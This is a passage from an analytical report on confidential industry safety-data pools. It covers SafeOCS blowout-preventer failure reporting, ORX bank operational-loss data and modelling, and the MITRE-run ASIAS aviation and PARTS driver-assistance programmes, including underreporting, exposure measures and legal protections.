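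BSEE therefore can't penalise an operator based on its SafeOCS report, even though BSEE sponsored the programme. A claimant's lawyer can't obtain the report from the statistics bureau for use in court. SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* says the data are also exempt from freedom of information requests.

According to PolicyRisk, the Interior Department receives an automatic email for each report with the date, the company's name and a reference number as proof of compliance. Officials can therefore count each company's reports without reading them.

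The Act protects only the information that the statistical agency holds. The operator keeps its own maintenance records and sends a failure report to the manufacturer, and a court could order either company to hand over its documents. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has less reason to worry about reporting to SafeOCS, but its own engineers' records are as much of a risk as before.

### Fewer reported failures

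Operators reported 337 failures in the Gulf of Mexico in 2023, down from 1,129 in 2017, the first full year of reporting, and the fewest in any year since reporting began. The number fell even though 2023 was the busiest year on record in BOP days, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' measure of exposure. A BOP day is a day when a rig's blowout preventer was in use or under maintenance and could have failed. For rigs that carry a second stack, the bureau multiplies the days by 1.69 to allow for the extra parts. The failure rate in 2023 was 20.6 per 1,000 BOP days, compared with 48.9 for 2017–2023 as a whole.

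Most of the failures were harmless because crews found them during maintenance, inspection or testing. Only two of the 5,562 failures in those seven years released more than a barrel of fluid from a well into the sea. For subsea preventers, the improvement gets smaller as the failures get more serious:

| Subsea preventers | 2017–22 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found out of operation, per 1,000 BOP days out of operation | 128 | 36 | −72% |
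| Failures in operation, per 1,000 BOP days in operation | 15.9 | 8.1 | −49% |
| Unplanned stack pulls per 100 successful deployments | 4.3 | 4.3 | almost none |

A company can easily leave out a leaking hose that a mechanic replaced on deck, but everyone on the rig notices a stack pull. The pattern could therefore mean that crews had stopped reporting some minor failures, or that better maintenance had prevented minor failures but not the ones that force a crew to retrieve the stack.

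The last row is weak evidence for either explanation because 2023 had only seven subsea stack pulls. Even if the true rate had halved, the chance of seeing seven or more would still be about 7%. The earlier rate may also be too low, since the statistics bureau began looking for unreported stack pulls only in 2019.

SafeOCS is less useful for a risk model that needs the failure rate of a single part. Regulators, which control hydraulic pressure, make up less than 3% of the parts in a typical subsea system but account for 11.4% of its failures. Regulators failed 587 times in 77,568 subsea BOP days, or 7.6 times per 1,000 days. That rate covers all the regulators on a rig together, so an analyst has to divide it by the number of regulators to get the rate for one. The statistics bureau publishes estimates of how many parts a typical system has, but RAPID-S53 records the parts on each rig, so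 its members should be able to calculate better failure rates than the public can.

### Failures missing from SafeOCS

Operators also send BSEE weekly reports on their wells, and the statistics bureau checks these for failures that were not reported to SafeOCS. It found 51 unreported stack pulls from 2019 to 2023, about half of all the stack pulls it knew of. In 2023 operators did not report three of the seven stack pulls on subsea systems and six of the nine on surface systems, whose preventers sit above the water.

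The operators had already mentioned these stack pulls to the regulator, so they were probably not trying to hide them. Somebody may have forgotten the second form or not known it was necessary. More surface failures go unreported, perhaps because full-time specialists look after subsea preventers, while a surface preventer is usually one of many jobs for the drill crew and the rig mechanic.

Some companies appear never to report failures. Of the 43 operators that worked on wells between 2017 and 2023, 20 reported none. These 20 accounted for 5.8% of BOP days, or about 6,600 days. Even at the surface systems' low average of 11.9 failures per 1,000 days, they would be expected to have nearly 80 failures, so luck can't plausibly explain why they reported none.

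Participation also seems to have fallen. In 2017, 18 of 25 active operators reported at least one failure, compared with 9 of 22 in 2023. Some of the other 13 may have had no failures to report, but fewer companies reporting would also lower the reported failure rate. The double reporting introduced by the 2023 rule can't explain much of this, because the rule took effect only on 23 October, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

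Since 2020, however, operators have reported more in-operation subsea failures to SafeOCS each year than the statistics bureau could find in their weekly reports, which the bureau takes as a sign of more complete reporting. At least part of the fall in those failures is therefore probably real. The fall in failures found during maintenance is harder to trust, because the weekly reports contain little information to check it against.

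The reports SafeOCS receives may not explain why the equipment failed. Every stack pull was supposed to lead to a root cause analysis, but in 2017 manufacturers and third parties did fewer of these analyses than expected, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BSEE Releases 2017 Blowout Prevention Report* (2018). The experts who review SafeOCS reports can ask the operator for clarification, but they don't examine the broken part or interview the crew. SafeOCS has tried to improve the reports by replacing free text with fixed choices, most recently in January 2026.

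### The voluntary near-miss pool

The Industry Safety Data programme continues the original idea of sharing near misses. It covers many more kinds of events than preventer failures, including injuries, transport incidents and jobs that a worker stopped because they seemed unsafe.

Nine companies took part in the pilot: six oil companies, two drilling companies and one service company. They supplied records from 2014 to 2017 under CIPSEA and non-disclosure agreements, and the organisers provided secure rooms for handling the data. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the statistics bureau combined the companies' different databases without requiring them to reformat their data. This made joining easier, but the companies may have had different thresholds for recording a near miss.

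BSEE's director said that participation in SafeOCS had risen from 3% to 59% (BSEE, 2018). If he meant the voluntary programme, the 59% can't be a share of companies, because the pilot's six oil companies were only about a quarter of the operators active in the Gulf in 2017. It may be their share of production or drilling. After the pilot ended in 2019, the statistics bureau opened the programme to every company working on the US outer continental shelf, and in 2024 it was still encouraging more of them to join.

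### Contract or statute

CIPSEA protects records from the regulator and the courts better than a contract does. RAPID-S53's members can promise one another secrecy, but a judge can still order one of them to produce its records. The statistics bureau can refuse such an order because Congress has forbidden it to disclose the records it collects.

The contract lets companies learn more from one another. RAPID-S53's members can search individual failures, discuss them in technical meetings and send out bulletins about faulty parts. SafeOCS updates its public dashboards every month, but it is not allowed to publish details that could identify a company unless that company consents. If only one operator uses a certain valve, SafeOCS might be unable to publish a useful warning about it.

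A legal duty to report covers companies that would never join a voluntary project, but the stack pulls missing from SafeOCS show that the duty alone doesn't make them all report. OREDA could threaten to cut off Total's access to the data when Total fell behind, whereas an operator that ignores SafeOCS can still read its public reports. CIPSEA also prevents the statistics bureau from using its confidential records to tell the regulator which operators haven't reported. The regulator could identify them by comparing the weekly well reports with the emails that confirm each submission.

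SafeOCS also depends more on politics. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases offshore areas to oil companies, creating the Marine Minerals Administration. The government had separated safety enforcement from leasing after Deepwater Horizon. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators fear the merger could weaken oversight. CIPSEA would still protect existing SafeOCS reports, but a new administration could stop requiring reports or stop sponsoring the programme.

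Companies can use both forms of protection by letting RAPID-S53 pass their reports to the statistics bureau. CIPSEA then protects the bureau's copy, while protection of the RAPID-S53 copy still depends on the members' contract.

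## Banks: pooled losses from errors, fraud and system failures

ORX (Operational Riskdata eXchange) is an association through which competing banks share records of their losses from errors, fraud, lawsuits and system failures. Banks call the chance of such losses operational risk, as opposed to the risk that borrowers default or markets fall. The records are more embarrassing than OREDA's because they include thefts by a bank's own staff and refunds to customers it misled, and there is no manufacturer to share the blame. Banks began pooling these records largely because international capital rules rewarded it. They still pool them, although regulators have moved to a standard formula that does not use other banks' losses.

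### What members report

ORX was founded in 2002. It is a not-for-profit association incorporated in Geneva and owned by its members, according to ORX's *About us*. It started with a core group of 12 members, according to *ORX seeks to double membership*. After five years it had 36 members and a database of 63,554 loss events worth €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. It now has more than 140 member firms, including insurers and asset managers. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) uses data from 79 banks and puts the database at 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in losses.

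ORX has a reciprocity rule like OREDA's, so a firm can join only if it can submit data that meet the reporting standards. In 2026 ORX charged £59,500 to join and £47,250 a year after that. Firms that don't want to exchange data can subscribe to ORX Lite, which includes the yearly loss reports. Only members can use the global exchange. They submit data four times a year and can download the pooled events line by line, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*.

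Laycock's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) set out the rules for ORX in detail. Banks had to report every event that cost them at least €20,000. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) introduced finer classes of events and causes.

ORX's main event types in Laycock's edition closely follow those in Basel II, the international bank capital rules of 2004. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, reproduce results from a 2004 survey of US banks that used the Basel types:

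| Event type | Example | Share of events | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader hides unauthorised trades | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| External fraud | A criminal forges a cheque | 39.0% | 5.1% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins a discrimination claim | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Clients, products and business practices | A bank misleads investors | 9.2% | 79.8% |
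| Damage to physical assets | A flood ruins a branch | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Business disruption and system failures | A computer system breaks down | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk pays the wrong firm | 35.3% | 9.6% |

(The rest were unclassified frauds and other events.) 0.4% of the events, all involving clients and products, accounted for 67% of the money lost. That is about 70 events a year with an average loss of nearly $80 million, so a single bank could easily go years without one.

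System failures may look cheap partly because of what counts as a loss. Under Laycock's rules, a bank whose cash machines fail for a weekend does not report the fees it would have earned. It also does not report events that never reach its profit and loss account, so ORX collects few near misses. Even so, ORX reports that the average technology and infrastructure failure cost nearly three times as much in 2025 as before.

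Banks also have to decide what counts as one event. If a bank wrongly rounds charges in its own favour and refunds 1,000 customers €500 each, Laycock's rules treat this as a single loss of €500,000 because the refunds have the same cause. If the bank instead recorded 1,000 separate losses, it would report none of them, since each is below the €20,000 reporting threshold.

### How ORX protects and checks the data

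Laycock describes several ways ORX made it harder to identify a bank. Members reported the country of each loss but received the pooled data by region. ORX added new members' past losses only in batches from at least four banks, so that nobody could attribute a block of old records to the newest member. When a bank left, its records stayed in the pool, because removing them would have shown which were its own.

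ORX also used an intermediary when it checked the quality of the banks' data. It tested the data and sent any queries to the accounting firm PwC, which contacted the bank concerned and passed on its answer. A working group of members then decided whether the data were good enough to release. Each bank was expected to have an independent party review its data every year, but the reviewer could be another department of the same bank.

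These measures can't hide which banks suffered the largest losses. Anyone who saw a €4.9 billion loss from unauthorised trading in 2008 would know it was Société Générale's. But such a loss is already public, so including it in the pool reveals little.

Lawsuits are a harder problem because a bank often sets money aside for a case long before it ends, and the other side's lawyers would like to know how much. Laycock therefore allowed banks to withhold the amount until they settled the case, unless they had already published it. Banks still reported legal fees as they arose.

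This protects the banks but makes recent years look better than they were. If a bank first pays lawyers in 2025 and settles for €200 million in 2028, the event keeps its 2025 date, so the 2025 total rises three years later. ORX's *Global banks report lowest operational risk losses in a decade* (2024) gave 2023 as the lowest year in ten. *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* then reported a low of €13.8 billion for 2024, and the 2026 report gave 2025 as the lowest in five years. Late settlements would produce this pattern, in which the latest year repeatedly appears to be the lowest.

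Some of the fall is probably real. ORX says large past losses have made product managers more careful about how they treat customers. Losses from improper business practices fell to €3.2 billion in 2023, from an average of €8.5 billion over the previous five years. But these are the losses most likely to end up in court, so the 2023 figure may still rise.

### How banks use pooled losses in a model

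Banks must fund themselves partly with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors are affected. Under Basel II, the simplest method set the capital for operational risk at 15% of a bank's average gross income over three years. With its regulator's approval, a bank could use its own model instead. The model had to estimate the yearly loss that the bank had only a 0.1% chance of exceeding, using relevant external data among its inputs.

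Regulators generally expected these models to require less capital than the standard methods. According to Shevchenko and Peters, major Australian banks each held about A$1.8–2.5 billion against operational risk in 2012. A model that reduced this by a tenth would have freed at least A$180 million per bank, so the cost of joining a data pool was minor by comparison.

Basel II did not require banks to join ORX. They could also buy databases of publicly reported losses, but one of the main ones covered only losses above $1 million. ORX had a much lower threshold and included losses that had never appeared in the press.

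Most banks with their own models separated how often losses occur from how large they are. The number of losses in a year, N, comes from a frequency distribution, often a Poisson distribution. The size of each loss, X, comes from a severity distribution, in which most losses are small and a few are enormous. The total for the year is

X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

A computer can draw a value for N, draw that many losses and add them up, then repeat this for a million simulated years. The required capital is the amount that the bank's total annual losses exceed in only one of every thousand years.

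According to *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009), banks often estimated how often losses occur from their own data, and how large they are from their own and external losses together. Suppose a bank has made two payment errors of more than €1 million in ten years, or 0.2 a year. Neither was above €10 million, and two errors are too few to estimate how often one that large will occur. The pool contains 400 payment errors of more than €1 million, and 40 of them were above €10 million. If the bank's errors resemble the others, a tenth of its errors above €1 million will exceed €10 million, or one every 50 years on average.

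This method uses the pool only to estimate severity, although two errors are not much evidence about frequency either. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2009) instead estimates both from a weighted combination of the bank's losses, industry data and expert opinion. OREDA's estimator allows for differences between sites in a similar way.

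Even with a very large pool, a bank can't directly measure a loss that occurs once in a thousand years. Shevchenko and Peters calculated that a bank with ten losses a year would need about a million observed losses to estimate the size of such a loss to within 10%, assuming a fairly typical severity distribution. ORX now has more than a million events, but they come from many different businesses and kinds of failure, so a bank can't treat them as one sample. It has to assume a shape for the severity distribution and extend the curve far beyond the data.

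### What the threshold does to the average

Suppose a bank has 100 losses in a year, and reports only those of at least €20,000:

| Losses | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 each | 80 | €400,000 | €5,000 |
| €50,000 each | 15 | €750,000 | €50,000 |
| €500,000 each | 5 | €2,500,000 | €500,000 |
| All losses | 100 | €3,650,000 | €36,500 |
| Reported losses | 20 | €3,250,000 | €162,500 |

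The average reported loss is about 4.5 times the true average. If an analyst multiplies the reported average by all 100 losses, the estimated yearly total is €16.25 million instead of €3.65 million. Multiplying it by the 20 reported losses gives €3.25 million, which is only 11% too low. Frequency and severity therefore need to be measured above the same threshold. ORX's 2023 average of €231,651 per event likewise covers only losses large enough to report.

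A bank that wants to include smaller losses can fit a truncated distribution. If f(x) is the density of all losses and F(T) is the share below the threshold T, the reported losses have the density f(x) / (1 − F(T)). Fitting this formula to the reported losses gives an estimate of the whole distribution. The estimate below T depends on the assumed shape, since the pool has no data there.

*On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) notes that a bank combining sources with different thresholds may have to apply the higher threshold to all its data. A bank that records losses from €10,000 would then discard those below ORX's higher threshold when adding ORX's data.

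The absence of failed banks can bias the data in the other direction. Shevchenko and Peters point out that external databases usually have no data from companies that collapsed. Barings Bank went bankrupt in 1995 because of one rogue trader's losses, and a database of surviving banks would miss this kind of loss. ORX keeps former members' records, which helps, but a failing bank might never submit the loss that ruined it.

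### Whether other banks' losses are relevant

If the other banks in the pool were 16 times as large as the bank in the payment example, and the size of a loss grew with the fourth root of a bank's size, the analyst would halve every pooled loss. If 180 of the 400 errors were still above €1 million after this adjustment and 12 were above €10 million, one in 15 of the bank's large errors should exceed €10 million, or one every 75 years instead of every 50.

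A single multiplier may not be enough to adjust losses for bank size. Ganegoda and Evans (2012), in *A scaling model for severity of operational losses using generalized additive models*, found that larger banks had larger losses and a higher proportion of extreme ones. For very large banks, the fitted distribution had a tail so heavy that its average was not finite. Multiplying all of a small bank's losses by the same number can't produce a tail that heavy.

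Total losses don't rise in proportion to size either. Curti, Mihov and Frame (2018), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, found that the largest US banking groups lost more per dollar of assets than other large groups, mainly because they failed in their duties to clients or designed faulty products. ORX measures exposure by gross income, which has a similar weakness. A bank that earns more by raising its fees looks more exposed even if it handles no more payments.

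The number of losses also varies by country. In 2023 ORX recorded 4,045 losses per firm in Brazil and 914 in France. Most of the Brazilian losses came from disputes with employees, so a French bank would learn little from them about its own likely legal costs.

Part of the difference between banks seems to come from how well they are run. Curti and Migueis (2016), in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses*, found that a bank's past losses, especially their frequency, helped predict its exposure to very large ones. This supports the practice of taking frequency from a bank's own records. Curti and Migueis (2023), in *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk*, found that past losses still helped predict future losses after accounting for many financial characteristics. They suggest that past losses reflect hard-to-measure factors, such as the quality of a bank's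 controls and its attitude to risk. One bank's losses may therefore be a poor guide to those of another with the same income and assets.

Other banks' data can still help. In *Quantifying and Stress Testing Operational Risk with Peer Banks' Data*, Abdymomunov and Curti (2020) adjusted losses from large US banking groups for total assets and the quality of risk management. Adding these losses to a bank's own made its risk estimates more stable. A bank's required capital could otherwise jump after a single large loss, though stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. The study used data that banks had submitted to their supervisors. An ORX member would find the same adjustment difficult because it doesn't know which bank had each loss or how well that bank was run.

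### After regulators dropped the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets the international rules, agreed to replace banks' own operational risk models with a standard formula. The new formula is based mainly on a bank's income and other measures of the size of its business. Countries can also make it depend on the bank's own losses over the past ten years, but other banks' losses play no part. The European Union has chosen to ignore even a bank's own losses when setting its capital, according to EBA's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025). (The EBA is the EU's banking regulator.)

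The change removed the main reason for setting up ORX, but banks still pool their loss data through it. Its report on 2023 covered 82 banks and its 2026 report covered 79, more than twice the total membership ORX had after five years.

One reason is that banks already had other uses for the data. Laycock's list included comparing a bank with its peers, deciding how much insurance to buy and checking whether imagined disasters were plausible. Banks may also keep using internal models to decide how much capital they want to hold, even if regulators no longer accept the results. ORX has also added services, including one for cyber risk, so members now pay for more than the loss data.

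Contributing to ORX also takes a bank relatively little extra work if it has already collected and classified its losses. The EBA says that all but the smaller EU banks must still keep ten years of loss records, even though these don't affect how much capital they must hold.

The two sets of records will be easier to combine if regulators and ORX classify losses the same way. When the EBA proposed its own categories, ORX warned that some were too broad or might overlap, and that banks would apply them inconsistently. Comparisons between banks could then give "a false sense of accuracy". ORX had an interest in promoting its own categories, but the warning applies to any pool whose members classify their own failures.

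## Airlines and carmakers: data held by a third party

American airlines and carmakers pool safety data through MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Members of OREDA and ORX can search one another's anonymised records, but an airline or carmaker that sends data to MITRE sees only its own records and the results MITRE calculates from the combined data. The airline programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began in 2007. Carmakers adapted the idea in 2018 for the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS).

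MITRE is a trusted third party, an organisation outside the competing firms that receives, checks and holds their data. OREDA's members pay a project manager to do a similar job, whereas the US government pays for MITRE's work.

### What airlines give to ASIAS

In 1996 two airliner crashes killed 340 people. A White House commission then told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to cut the fatal accident rate by four-fifths in ten years. According to ASIAS, a joint team from government and industry reported in autumn 2007 that the rate had fallen by 83%. The ASIAS programme started only then, so it did not cause the fall. It was an attempt to find hazards before they caused accidents, at a time when there were few crashes left to study.

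Airlines mainly contribute flight recorder data and voluntary reports from pilots and mechanics. The recorders log an aircraft's speed, height and control settings throughout every flight, and the reports describe mistakes and hazards. ASIAS also receives reports from air traffic controllers, who have a separate reporting programme. MITRE adds radar tracks, weather records and other government data.

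Seven airlines signed up for ASIAS in 2007. By 2013 it had voluntary safety data from airlines that operated 95% of US scheduled airline flights, according to the US transport department's inspector general. By September 2020 it covered 41 airlines and 99% of airline operations. More than 220 operators now take part, including business jet and helicopter operators. NBAA, the business aviation association, tells its members that many of them don't generate enough data to understand their own risks.

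### What MITRE may show, and to whom

Each operator owns the data it submits, and no other participant can see it directly. MITRE removes identifying details, such as the names in safety reports, and compares each airline with a combined figure for the others. An airline can learn that its pilots brake late more often than average, but not which airline does best.

ASIAS's published principles forbid punitive use of the information. Participants may use it only to find, monitor and reduce safety problems across the whole system. The principles don't explicitly forbid comparisons of named airlines, but the access rules have nearly the same effect as a ban.

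Government rules support this promise. The FAA may not use flight-recorder data from an approved airline programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A 2012 law also stops the FAA from releasing voluntarily submitted safety data to the public. As with SafeOCS, a court could still demand an airline's own copies.

For most of ASIAS's history, an executive board of airlines, aircraft manufacturers, labour groups and government agencies decided which studies MITRE could do. Including labour groups made sense because their members write the reports and have the most to lose if somebody misuses them. Since 2024 ASIAS has been part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which is now responsible for protecting participants' trust and reviewing each analysis.

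Accident investigators have only limited access to ASIAS data. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an agreement that lets the National Transportation Safety Board ask ASIAS's leaders whether they have information that could help an investigation. The agreement applies only to accidents in the United States that involve a US airline.

The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the FAA's own safety inspectors received some information from ASIAS, but not the national trends that could have improved their oversight of airlines. It had already criticised inspectors' limited access in 2013. Airlines might stop contributing if inspectors could open their files, but national trends don't identify any airline, so there seems to be little reason to withhold them from inspectors. The FAA agreed to provide better data.

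### Hazards that one airline could not see

An instrument landing system guides aircraft to the runway with radio beams. A vehicle or another aircraft near the antennas can distort a beam, and an autopilot may follow the distorted signal. In 2021 ASIAS completed a study of abnormal landing signals, and the FAA warned airlines about the danger.

According to ASIAS, this study was possible only with "fused" data, meaning flight-recorder data, safety reports and radar tracks that MITRE had matched by flight. An airline could see in its recordings that an aircraft had pitched up unexpectedly, and the pilot might have reported it. But the airline would probably not know what was near the antenna at the time, or whether other airlines had had the same problem there. Participants agreed to this matching only in 2015, eight years after the programme began.

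Aircraft approaching two parallel runways at Denver's airport sometimes came close enough to set off their collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend. An airline's recorder shows the alarm on its own aircraft, but the other aircraft may belong to a competitor. A team from the FAA and industry used ASIAS's analysis to assess the collision risk, and in 2022, after a decade of work, the airport adopted an approach to one of the runways at an angle of three degrees.

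ASIAS has shown fewer results on new kinds of failure. The Boeing 737 MAX's trim system could move by itself, and this fault contributed to two crashes abroad. ASIAS studied the aircraft for cases of the fault in 2019, after the crashes, and its own history doesn't mention any earlier warning.

### Why flights work as a denominator

The number of flights is a good measure of exposure because airlines and air traffic control both log flights, and because each flight normally has one take-off and one landing, when many of the dangers arise. Flight recorders also run on uneventful flights, so the same data give the number of events and the number of flights. Hours in the air would be a better denominator for a hazard such as turbulence, which can happen at any point in a long flight.

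Voluntary reports alone can't show how often an event happens, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. Suppose two airlines each make 100,000 landings a year, 300 of them too fast. Pilots at the first airline trust the programme and report 120 of the fast landings, while pilots at the second airline report 30.

| | First airline | Second airline |
|---|---|---|
| Landings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
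| Fast landings in recorder data | 300 | 300 |
| Fast landings that pilots reported | 120 | 30 |
| Rate from recorders, per 1,000 landings | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Apparent rate from reports, per 1,000 landings | 1.2 | 0.3 |

When airlines are compared by their pilots' reports, the one whose pilots report less looks safer. If its managers won the pilots' trust and reports rose from 30 to 90, the airline would seem to have become three times as dangerous. The reports are still useful because they contain explanations a flight recorder can't provide, such as crew fatigue or a late instruction from a controller.

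Recorder data also avoid much of the inconsistent coding found in OREDA, because MITRE can apply one definition of a fast landing to every airline's recordings instead of relying on each airline to classify its own. This gives a rate of near misses, but a risk model would also need the probability that a fast landing ends in a crash, which is hard to estimate because crashes are so rare.

### What carmakers give to PARTS

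Thirteen carmakers have contributed data to PARTS since it began, and those taking part sell about 90% of new vehicles in the United States, according to *PARTS* by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA and the carmakers each have one vote on the governing board, which acts only when everyone agrees.

The partners study driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. For their main studies, the carmakers supply lists of the vehicles they have sold and the systems fitted to each one. MITRE matches these lists to police crash reports by vehicle identification number.

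Carmakers therefore don't report their own failures, so none of them can improve its results by leaving out a crash. SafeOCS depends on drilling companies to report their own failures, and they miss many. Police reports have gaps too, especially for minor crashes, but carmakers don't control those gaps.

### Measuring exposure without knowing the mileage

The police reports don't include how far each car has driven, so PARTS estimates how much cars are on the road from how often they are hit from behind. Automatic braking should stop a car from hitting the one in front, but should have little effect on how often the car itself is hit from behind. If cars with automatic braking are hit from behind twice as often as cars without it, they are probably on the road about twice as much.

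The partners tested this assumption in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Nine carmakers supplied mileage for 8.6 million vehicles, using odometer readings taken at dealers or data sent by the vehicles.

| | With automatic braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that hit the car in front | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Cars hit from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
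| Distance driven (billion miles) | 66.8 | 23.7 |
| Hit the car in front, per 100 hit from behind | 24 | 50 |
| Hit the car in front, per billion miles | 91 | 220 |

In the raw data, automatic braking appears to prevent 53% of these crashes by the first measure and 58% by the second. Some of this apparent effect comes from other features of the cars, such as their age. After adjusting for model year, calendar year, state and whether the car belonged to a fleet, PARTS estimated reductions of 48% and 50%.

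Cars with automatic braking were also hit from behind 6% less often per mile, so the assumption isn't quite right. But the error is small, and would make a true reduction of 50% look like 47%.

Only 44% of the relevant cars in crashes had a usable mileage figure, and coverage varied between carmakers. But the partners found they could estimate a car's mileage on a given date to within about 500 miles, even from readings up to two years apart. Yearly totals may therefore be enough for many studies, in which case carmakers wouldn't have to hand over records of individual trips.

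### How well the systems work

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used equipment data on 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, covering 168 models from 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched this data to 21.2 million crashes that police in 16 states had reported. It found 7.7 million of the carmakers' vehicles in those crashes, of which 2.1 million were relevant to the study.

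| System | Type of crash | Reduction in all crashes | Reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the car in front | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5%* | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | No significant reduction | No significant reduction |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
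| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

(*Only crashes with at least a possible injury.)

The estimate for automatic braking is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 49.7% for all crashes. The reduction in all crashes rose from 45.5% in cars from 2015–2017 to 51.6% in cars from 2021–2023. The reduction in fatal and serious crashes was smaller, at 41.8%. PARTS had data on far fewer pedestrian crashes, so it can't tell whether braking for pedestrians works better in severe crashes than in mild ones.

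These figures measure the effect of fitting a system to a car, because the police reports and equipment lists don't show whether the system was on. If a third of drivers switch lane keeping off, the system may work much better for the rest than the table suggests. A regulator deciding whether to require the system would still need the lower figure, since it includes drivers who switch the system off.

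PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) reports conditions in which cars with these systems were in crashes unusually often. For automatic braking, these included older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. For pedestrian braking, the only such group was pedestrians and cyclists aged 15 to 19. Cars with lane systems were in crashes more often than expected when the driver was 65 or over, and on roads with three lanes or with five or more.

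These results show engineers which conditions to investigate, but the analysis did not measure how well the systems worked in each one. For example, older drivers might be more likely to switch a system off or own an earlier version of it.

PARTS publishes results for a class of vehicle only if the class includes models from at least three carmakers. Each carmaker can compare its own cars with the combined figure, but the public can't find out whose brakes work best. The combined figure also doesn't show how much the brakes differ. MITRE could probably publish that spread without naming anyone, as OREDA's handbooks do.

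### Why driverless-car firms hold back

PARTS's studies cover cars with human drivers. Companies that run driverless cars have to report certain crashes to the government, but rarely share more than they must. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) investigated why by interviewing twelve employees who worked with crash and near-miss data at twelve organisations.

One reason is that the data reveal how a company builds its system. Engineers have to find the important moments in huge amounts of driving data, label them and turn them into material for training or testing. A competitor could learn from the result what the company considers difficult and how it tries to solve those problems. The work is also expensive, and interviewees described disputes over sharing data even within their own companies.

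The interviewees also saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. Airlines have less reason to see it that way because they buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers and land at the same airports. An airline that warns others about a faulty landing signal therefore loses little advantage. A driverless-car company sells the driving system itself, and knowing how to avoid crashes is a large part of what makes its product better.

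Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that a lack of incentive keeps companies from sharing data more than a lack of tools does. Twelve interviews can't establish how common these views are, and employees who handle data don't necessarily decide company policy. But the explanation fits PARTS, where carmakers have agreed to share equipment lists and mileage, which reveal little about how a system works.

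One proposal is a shared simulator of dangerous road situations. A company could contribute a situation, such as a cyclist coming out from behind a bus, without revealing how its own car responded, and other companies could test their cars in it. This would help engineers find weaknesses, but it wouldn't produce a failure rate, because nobody would know how often each situation occurs on real roads or how often cars handled it badly.

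Mandatory reports don't fully solve the problem either. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, even the most comprehensive public datasets lack details such as the exact time of a crash and the car's speed at that moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, as reported in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026). It also concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Outsiders can therefore estimate a crash rate for a company with a large fleet, but learn much less about near misses and their causes.

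### What a third party solves and what it costs

A third party can combine records that would be useless if the companies anonymised them first, but too revealing if they shared them directly with competitors. MITRE needs the vehicle identification number to match a car to a police report, and needs to know which flight a pilot's report describes. Once it has matched the records, it can replace the identifying details with codes. Companies then have to trust only MITRE with the originals, rather than every competitor.

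The drawback is that every participant depends on MITRE to do the analysis. An airline that suspects a wider problem has to ask for a study, and in 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests to ASIAS. PARTS's unanimity rule also lets a single carmaker block a study that might embarrass it, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

Collecting the data doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In 2012 the inspector general reported that the FAA was not using air traffic controllers' voluntary reports effectively, according to Claims Journal (2012), although a union official disagreed. After several near-collisions at airports in early 2023, another audit still found gaps in how the FAA shared and analysed runway safety data (summarised in AIN's *U.S. DOT Audit Report Finds FAA Working To Improve Runway Safety*, 2025).

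Both programmes also depend on public money. The FAA funds ASIAS, according to NBAA (2017), and the transport department pays all of PARTS's costs except the carmakers' staff time. Public funding makes it easy to join and means MITRE doesn't need the companies' fees, but it also removes some of the pressure to contribute. Kia and Nissan were among PARTS's eleven participating carmakers in November 2025 but supplied no vehicle data for that month's study, and any company can read the published results for free.

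Carmakers can leave PARTS at any time, and NHTSA says the funding arrangements may change. If the government stopped paying, the companies would have to decide whether the results were worth paying for, as OREDA's members do at the start of each phase.

Legal protection matters more for ASIAS than for PARTS, because a pilot who reports a mistake needs to know that the FAA won't use the report as evidence. NHTSA's description of PARTS mentions no comparable law. The carmakers can manage without one while they contribute only equipment lists and mileage, but they would probably want one before handing over records of brake failures.

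## Wind, chemicals and hydrogen: attempts to repeat OREDA

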